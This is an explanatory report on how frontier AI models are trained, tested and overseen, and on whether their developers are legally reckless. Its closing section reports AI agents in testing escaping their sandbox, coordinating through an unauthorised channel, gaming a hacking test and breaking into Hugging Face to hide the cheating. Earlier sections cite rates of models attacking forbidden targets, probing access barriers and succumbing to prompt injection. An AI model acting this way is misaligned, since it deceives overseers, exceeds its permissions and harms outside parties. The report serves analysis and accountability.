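# Is Rapid, Data-Hungry Frontier AI Development Reckless? Safety Practices and Oversight of Large-Scale Training

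## How frontier models are trained, tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and training one takes a very large amount of computing power. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. The models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without anyone watching each step. Critics say the companies are reckless because they build the models too fast, train them on too much data that nobody has looked through, and allow too little outside scrutiny. The companies disagree. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the order of the steps in building a model and who gets to see them.

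GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a reasonable example because OpenAI has published documents about the model's data, testing and use inside the company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier the same year, is an example of some of what those documents leave out.

### Collecting the data

A model is a huge list of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running examples through the model. EU law requires developers to publish a short summary of these examples. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form, so the true amounts could be far larger.

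Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own web crawler. OpenAI says the crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company also used material from partner organisations, interactions with products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' privacy settings), examples that professionals wrote for the purpose, and synthetic data generated by earlier models such as GPT-5.6. Software then filtered the collection for duplicates, illegal content and personal information. Outsiders can't inspect the resulting training set.

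### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help it predict text. Developers don't choose these abilities individually and have to find out afterwards which ones the model has learned.

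The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Engineers also save copies during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. At this stage the model exists only inside the company, and outsiders ordinarily don't see it.

Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips that do the arithmetic) at a site in Texas. It was also the first OpenAI model for which other models did a significant part of the training supervision. *GPT-6*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect.ai, gives an outside estimate that pre-training ran from about January to July 2026.

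### Computing power and the legal thresholds

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the total from the sizes of the model and dataset where it can, and otherwise from the number of chips and how long they ran.

Take Llama 3.1-405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. So:

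6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That agrees with Epoch AI's own figure for the model. The other method multiplies chips by speed by time. Suppose that each of 100,000 chips manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they pass 10^25 operations in a little over two days and 10^26 in a little over three weeks. (The speed is an assumption, so this gives a feel for the scale and is no estimate for Astra.)

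Lawmakers have used two thresholds for the amount of computation used in training to decide which models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, which places extra duties on its developer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked.

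The rules count operations rather than measuring the abilities people worry about, mostly because a developer can calculate the number in advance. A duty can then apply before anyone has tested the model or agreed on which tests to trust. Few organisations can afford runs of this size, so the threshold also excludes universities and small firms. Computing power is also a rough guide to ability, and Epoch AI finds that it correlates with scores on standard tests. When officials settled on these figures in 2023, 10^25 was just below the total for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25, and 10^26 was above the total for every known model.

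The compute thresholds have not changed as models have grown. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations and could not rule out another 22. In figures from July 2026, it estimated that the computing power used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

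The exact number of training operations is often a trade secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). When it is, Epoch AI estimates the number from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training methods also get more efficient, so a newer model can do more with the same number of operations. The thresholds are a decent way to pick out which developers should face questions, but a poor measure of how dangerous a given model is.

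### Reinforcement learning

A base model next goes through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a large number of tasks, and the training process scores each attempt and adjusts the model towards whatever earned a reward. This is how OpenAI's models learn to write out a "chain of thought", a long stretch of working, before they answer. OpenAI also trains its models on examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its written rules for their behaviour. Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution.

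Many of the tasks involve tools, for instance to run code. The model starts to act on computers at this stage, so mistakes during training can have effects outside it. The same is true of testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of the company's models, during internal cybersecurity tests in July, got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

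OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring of all RL training and tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If the monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

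Reinforcement learning produces a series of snapshots, each a candidate for the final model. Developers may also keep a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, for testing. The company's researchers and monitoring staff can see all of these versions, but the public can't, and outside testers see a snapshot only if the company gives them access.

### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do when it is made to try. Testers usually switch off the safeguards so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with the model, describes a test in which staff had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more it had one for the official release. In biology,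 Astra scored 55.8% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which 36 human experts had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI notes that scores like these are a minimum, because better prompting or more time could raise them.

Separate tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. After the July incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that was off limits. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Astra did less well on another test, in which the model ran into an access barrier during ordinary office work. It looked for a way round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Astra was both the better hacker and the better behaved model, which is a good reason to keep capability and behaviour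 results separate.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards, which include the refusals that developers train into it, the software that blocks dangerous answers, and the rules about who gets access. Gray Swan, a security company, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in material that the model would read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one got through was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

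A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It is harder to tell how much a good result proves, especially because models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

### Internal deployment

Before a company releases a model to the public, its own employees use it, mainly to write code. The model has access to internal systems during this period. The company gets useful work from it and a record of its behavior that employees and monitoring staff can see.

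According to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic saw early signs in training that the model would be very capable, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wide internal use. It had not done this with any earlier model. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal infrastructure. Staff got an early version on 24 February, and Anthropic published the system card about six weeks later, in early April.

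OpenAI tightened its procedure for Astra over the summer. By 7 August it had concluded that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its frontier safety framework, which ties dangerous abilities to required safeguards. According to OpenAI, the framework calls for safeguards even when only employees use such a model. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, monitored all of its tool use, and required it to pass behaviour tests before internal use. It also restricted use for a period before giving staff wider access.

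### Limited release and public release

OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to a White House official quoted in Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also made the release decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient.

On 3 September, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra. It wanted to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers over the following days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

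Anthropic kept Mythos Preview in limited release, giving it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work only. It has since released models in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available for general use, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, is the same model with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Public release lets many more people probe a model, but mostly from the outside. Customers send requests and get answers, while the company keeps the weights. Meta, by contrast, publishes the weights of its Llama models, so people can run and alter the models themselves. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

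### Who checks, and when

Several kinds of people may examine a model today:

- Company safety teams design and run most of the tests.
- Contracted evaluators such as SecureBio, Gray Swan and Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, test models by arrangement with the developer.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates advanced models for serious risks.
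- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took on a longer name with "Super Intelligence" in it in October 2026, does similar work within the Department of Commerce.
- The EU AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Britain and the United States founded their government institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of private evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

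Most publicly reported testing happens late in development. Except where noted, Anthropic ran the tests in the Mythos Preview card on the final snapshot. OpenAI built several of its behaviour tests for Astra after training had finished. It collected some of Astra's training data as late as 6 August and released the model four weeks later, so it had at most four weeks to test the finished model. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and told OpenAI that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. It didn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Pre-training had begun about eight months before this testing, if the outside estimate of the start date is right.

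Both companies run some checks earlier than this. Anthropic tests multiple snapshots and follows trends during training to help it understand what it has built, and OpenAI now monitors RL as it runs. But the strictest of these early checks are new. Anthropic held its first review before internal use in February 2026, and OpenAI made its own behaviour tests a condition of internal use only that summer, after the Hugging Face incident.

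## What it means to call AI development reckless

In everyday speech, "reckless" can mean little more than hasty. OpenAI had at most four weeks to test the finished version of GPT-6 Astra, which many people would call hasty. But many critics of the AI companies mean that the companies know they are endangering the public and carry on regardless. Lawyers have a fairly exact definition of that kind of wrong, which makes it a useful starting point.

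### The legal definition

The best-known US definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person is reckless who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew.

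Disregarding a risk, in this sense, means knowing about it and going ahead anyway. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", and the right threshold plausibly depends on how bad the harm would be. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of scratching a parked car is trivial, but the same chance of flooding a town is not.

A driver who is daydreaming, misses a school-zone sign and goes through at twice the limit is negligent, because a careful driver would have seen the sign. A driver who sees the sign and the children on the pavement, but speeds on to avoid being late for dinner, is reckless. The two drivers may do the same damage, but they differ in what they knew.

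A surgeon offers a patient an operation that kills three in ten people who have it. Without it, the patient will almost certainly die within months. The patient understands the odds and agrees. The surgeon knowingly takes a far larger risk than either driver, but is neither negligent nor reckless, because there is a good reason to take it.

Suppose, though, that waiting a day for a specialist would cut the risk of death from 30% to 10%, and the surgeon operates at once to avoid missing a golf trip. Operating is still better than not operating, but the surgeon had no good reason to add 20 percentage points of risk. Similarly, someone can think AI is well worth developing and still think a particular shortcut is indefensible.

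Under the Code, a person can also commit a crime by recklessly putting others in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Much of the charge against AI companies has this form, since the catastrophe critics fear most hasn't happened.

Recklessness is easily confused with negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. In civil law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, whether or not the person noticed the danger. The Code's criminal version is harder to prove because it also requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. Gross negligence is an extreme form of negligence that courts define in different ways. In California, it means a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct, and it doesn't require awareness of the risk. Strict liability doesn't depend on care, so a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's house generally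 has to pay, however careful it was.

Plaintiffs can plead more than one theory of liability in the same case. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state pleaded both negligence and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General also accused Altman of "reckless and willful" conduct.

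### Is a precaution worth its cost?

Nobody can take every possible precaution, so a court needs some way to tell which ones a reasonable person would take. Judge Learned Hand gave the most famous answer in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, with nobody aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner owed a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

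B < P × L

Hand had weighed costs in a similar way in 1932. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts his ruling that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, even though most tugs went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost.

Here is how the formula might apply to AI, with invented numbers. A developer could hold a model back for two months of extra testing. The delay would cost $5 billion and would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. P in this case is the reduction in the probability, because that's all the delay buys. So:

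0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The delay is worth twice what it costs, and a developer who skips it fails the test.

That makes the developer negligent but not yet reckless. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of civil law, defines a reckless person as one who knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious, and skips a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the risk that skipping it shows indifference. A ratio of two to one doesn't show indifference, because a decent manager with slightly different estimates could easily reach the opposite decision. If a $50 million monitoring system reduced the risk by the same amount, the ratio would be 200 to one, and skipping it would be much harder to explain as an honest misjudgement.

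The developer's costs aren't quite the right figure for B, either. If the two-month delay mostly sends customers to a rival, the rival gains much of what the developer loses, so society as a whole loses less than $5 billion. If the delay holds up a useful medicine, society may lose more.

### Where the formula breaks down

The worst problem is that nobody knows P. An insurer can estimate how often barges sink from records of past sinkings, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and the answer in the example is very sensitive to the guess. The delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Two people can therefore apply the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions. A sceptic who thinks the reduction is 0.01 points values the delay at $1 billion and releases the model, while a worried researcher who thinks it is a full point values it at $100 billion and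 chooses to wait.

Putting a figure on L doesn't always help. US agencies value a life saved by a safety rule at roughly $13 million. Multiplying that by eight billion people puts the loss from human extinction at about $100,000 trillion, before counting any future generations. The $5 billion delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 20 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, so the formula would justify nearly any delay to anyone who took the possibility of extinction at all seriously. Some people accept that conclusion, while others reasonably suspect that a method this sensitive to tiny guesses is uninformative.

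There is also a gap between what a precaution is worth to society and what it is worth to the company paying for it. L includes everybody's losses, but most of those losses fall on outsiders. Courts normally close the gap by making the company pay damages, which works only if the company has enough money. Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a stock market valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. A company worth $2 trillion can't pay for a $10 trillion disaster. The most its shareholders can lose is the company, so the 0.1-point reduction is worth at most this much to them:

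0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion

That's less than the $5 billion the delay would cost. Even if the courts worked perfectly, a developer who thought only about shareholders would skip the delay, although its benefits to everyone else would exceed its cost.

Insurance doesn't obviously fix this. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. Nuclear power has had the same problem for decades. Congress responded in 1957 by capping operators' liability at the most insurance they could get. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get some money quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

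The formula is still useful for comparing precautions, and it shows that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify an expensive precaution. But it can't prove to a sceptic that the chance exists.

### What a company can know

It isn't obvious what it means for an AI company to have known about a risk. A driver either saw a road sign or didn't, but an AI company may have thousands of employees, and the engineer who notices something odd in a log may never speak to the executive who approves the launch.

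American courts generally treat what employees learn through their work as known to the company. For serious crimes, the Model Penal Code sets a narrower test, requiring that a board member or senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Some prosecutors have argued more broadly that a company knows the combined facts that different employees knew separately. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument against the Bank of New England in 1987, but other judges have been wary because a company could then "know" something that no one in it had put together.

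The narrower test seems fairer because recklessness is a serious accusation. If the warning never reached anyone with the power to act on it, the company has a bad reporting system, which looks more like negligence.

Executives shouldn't be able to avoid being called reckless by choosing not to hear about dangers. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people as knowing about a danger if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Kierans and colleagues describe a milder form of this in the Japanese nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Juraku and Sugawara found that the industry's governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so safety problems persisted despite formally correct procedures. Kierans and colleagues worry that AI companies could repeat the pattern when they use models internally, where regulators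 can't see.

Calling a developer reckless requires showing that it knew of the risk, so the accusation is easiest to support against the most open developers. A company that tests its models rigorously and publishes hundreds of pages about their dangers provides evidence of what it knew, while a company that never looked can plead ignorance. Negligence law partly corrects for this, because failing to look can itself be negligent.

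Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk from one's own conduct, and an executive's general warning about AI is weaker evidence of that awareness than it may seem. The nonprofits suing five AI developers quote several executives on the dangers of AI. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That alarming figure covers the whole future of AI, including what rivals, governments and criminals might do with it. Amodei could believe it and also believe that Anthropic's next training run adds almost nothing to that risk, or even reduces it. To show awareness, a critic needs evidence that executives knew a specific activity was dangerous, such as testing a hacking model behind a weak barrier.

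### Risks to people who never agreed

A surgeon's patient agrees to the operation, but nobody has asked most of the world's population whether they agree to the risks of frontier AI. Many of them will never own shares in the companies or use the products.

People seem to hold imposed risks to a stricter standard. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts roughly a thousand times more danger from activities it chooses, such as skiing, than from ones it doesn't. Later researchers disputed both his method and the figure. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher defended a stricter standard on principle, arguing that someone who imposes a one-sided risk should pay for the harm even if they were careful. He contrasted this with the risk among drivers, who endanger one another about equally and so have little to complain about when everyone takes ordinary care. An AI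 developer looks much more like Fletcher's example of a pilot, who endangers the people living below but isn't endangered by them.

On the other hand, a rule that required everyone's agreement would forbid aeroplanes and most other things. It would also be hard to justify applying the rule only to action, since delay can harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might have helped to find. In practice, legislatures and regulators consent on behalf of people who can't be asked individually.

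A lack of consent probably doesn't make a risk unjustifiable by itself, but it does make the risk harder to justify. A company's profits should count for very little against a stranger's life, and it seems fair to expect the company to show that the risk is acceptable, not the stranger to show that it isn't.

This second idea is close to a public statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, organised in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that could outperform people at nearly every mental task) until most scientists agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, and the second requires a form of public consent.

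When The Decoder published *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed the warning, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said the warning wasn't calling for a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but was a "proposal to require adequate safety measures". That reading is generous, because a condition of broad scientific consensus could take decades to meet, and a single large group of dissenting experts could block it.

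Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought large language models were overrated and heading for a dead end, and called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn about the technology while building it. If LeCun was right about the models, the risk was never substantial and the companies were guilty of hype. Many of the harsher critics see the same contradiction but conclude that Amodei's warnings are true and development should stop.

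### Who makes the charge

Some of the sharpest criticism in 2026 came from inside the companies. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that neither employer was acting responsibly.

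Coxon criticized the two companies differently, however. Staff at OpenAI, Coxon said, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic understood the risks well, by this account, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Coxon wasn't using legal terms, but this account makes OpenAI much like the driver who hasn't properly read the sign, and Anthropic much like the one who has read it and is speeding up.

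Nolan reported that two of Coxon's colleagues publicly backed part of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking personally, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, the people who make decisions are worried, as the narrower test of corporate knowledge requires. But their worry is about AI in general, so the earlier caution about Amodei's 25% applies here too.

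Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or add safeguards. Anthropic thus defended the quality of its care without disputing that it knows about the danger.

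Two lawsuits followed in November 2026, both in San Francisco Superior Court. On 12 November, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The nonprofits allege that the companies know their systems don't consistently behave as intended, know that no reliable method exists to control them, and have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property themselves, which could be a serious obstacle for groups worried mainly about a future catastrophe.

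California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't face that obstacle. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the same law and for public nuisance, which means interfering with rights a whole community shares. The case centres on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. At a press conference, Bonta said OpenAI had "disregarded public safety" and "knowingly tested potentially dangerous AI models without proper oversight" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His description is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, although neither of his claims depends on proving it.

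The written allegations are more mixed. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting. Both allegations describe conscious risk-taking, though capability testers usually remove safeguards, so the second proves little unless the containment was also poor. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Only ignoring the signs would be reckless, since missing them is at most negligent. Bonta's lawyers have sensibly left both possibilities open, and OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

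The number of incidents may matter more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing only 27 cases. A reasonable developer might be surprised the first time this happened, but would find it difficult to claim surprise by the eightieth. Much depends, though, on how serious the incidents were and how many of them OpenAI noticed at the time.

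OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. If he is right, that reflects badly on the industry and makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and an order to stop the practices. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court could count differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. The order would be a greater threat. Both lawsuits are only weeks old and their allegations remain unproven. Even a final judgment might not settle whether anyone was reckless, because the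 plaintiffs can win without proving recklessness.

Critics' most prominent use of the word "reckless" is in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned share offering. The statement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own improved successors. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and they reject "its reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

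Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart.

It isn't entirely clear what they think is reckless. In the statement, the word describes an attempt to gain power. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release from the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the campaign, uses it for both building self-improving AI and consolidating power. The headline of the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) applies it to the race. These are different complaints, since a company could seek too much power while being very careful with its models.

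The list of names doesn't clear this up. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, best known online for wanting AI to go faster. They presumably disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Both can object to Anthropic's conduct, but their joint signature is poor evidence that the risk is substantial. The statement is strongest on awareness of the risk, since it relies on Anthropic's own warnings. It contains no estimate of the risk and no comparison with what a careful company would have done.

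### The charge in four premises

A full case that a company is reckless needs both of those things. It has four premises, and a critic has to establish all of them for that company, since the evidence against OpenAI may not apply to Google or Anthropic.

1. The way the company trains, tests and uses frontier models creates a substantial risk of serious harm to other people. The complaints about speed and unexamined data belong mainly here, because they matter most if they make harm more likely.
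2. The people who run the company are aware of that risk. If they aren't but should be, the right word is "negligent".
3. Nothing justifies taking the risk, including the benefits of AI and the fear that a less careful rival would get there first. If something does, the company is in the position of the surgeon.
4. The company's precautions fall far below what a reasonable developer in the same position would take. The complaint about too little outside scrutiny belongs mainly here. A company that falls only slightly short may be negligent, but it isn't reckless.

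## Whether the risk is substantial and known to developers

The first premise is about a substantial risk of serious harm, but frontier AI carries several risks, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Criminals or hostile governments can misuse a finished model. A model can also do damage while its developer is training or testing it, without anyone intending harm. The biggest fear is loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. A company could knowingly run one of these risks and not the others.

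### Misuse

The broadest review of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its contributors hold differing views, and the senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and leading sceptic of catastrophic forecasts.

They find that people already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has good data on how often. AI companies' security teams also report that criminals and state-linked groups use the models in cyberattacks. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them.

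Models have become much better at hacking since that review came out in February 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Defenders can use the same ability to fix the flaws, but people already use frontier models in damaging cyberattacks, so the risk is clearly substantial.

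The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect than the evidence on cyber risk, because it comes from tests and judgement rather than actual attacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, which is a weaker finding than showing that they would. A novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and written questions about virology don't test for those. But the harm would be so large that the risk could be substantial even at a low probability. To use invented numbers, if a model added a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. It therefore seems fair to call this risk substantial too.

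### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented accident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent here is a model working through a task by itself. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
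| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and staff found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI took the service offline and closed the gaps it had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
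| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the next day told the public |

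The agents escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the events of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, reports that about 1,200 agents used the channel and about 700 joined the attack.

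No person had told the agents to attack anyone. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents were taking a very difficult hacking test and had found a way to cheat within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could make the cheating look legitimate. The attack was pointless because the version of the scorer OpenAI was using didn't check how the agents had got their answers.

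California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* similarly concluded that the company missed some and failed to act on others. Neither "ignored" nor "missed" quite describes what happened on 27 June. Staff saw the sign, correctly linked it to agents using an internal service in an unintended way, and decided that the test could continue. That was a bad call by the people on duty. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. If a company knows everything that any of its employees know, OpenAI knew a lot by the end of June. Under a narrower test that counts only what senior managers knew, there is little evidence of knowledge in June.

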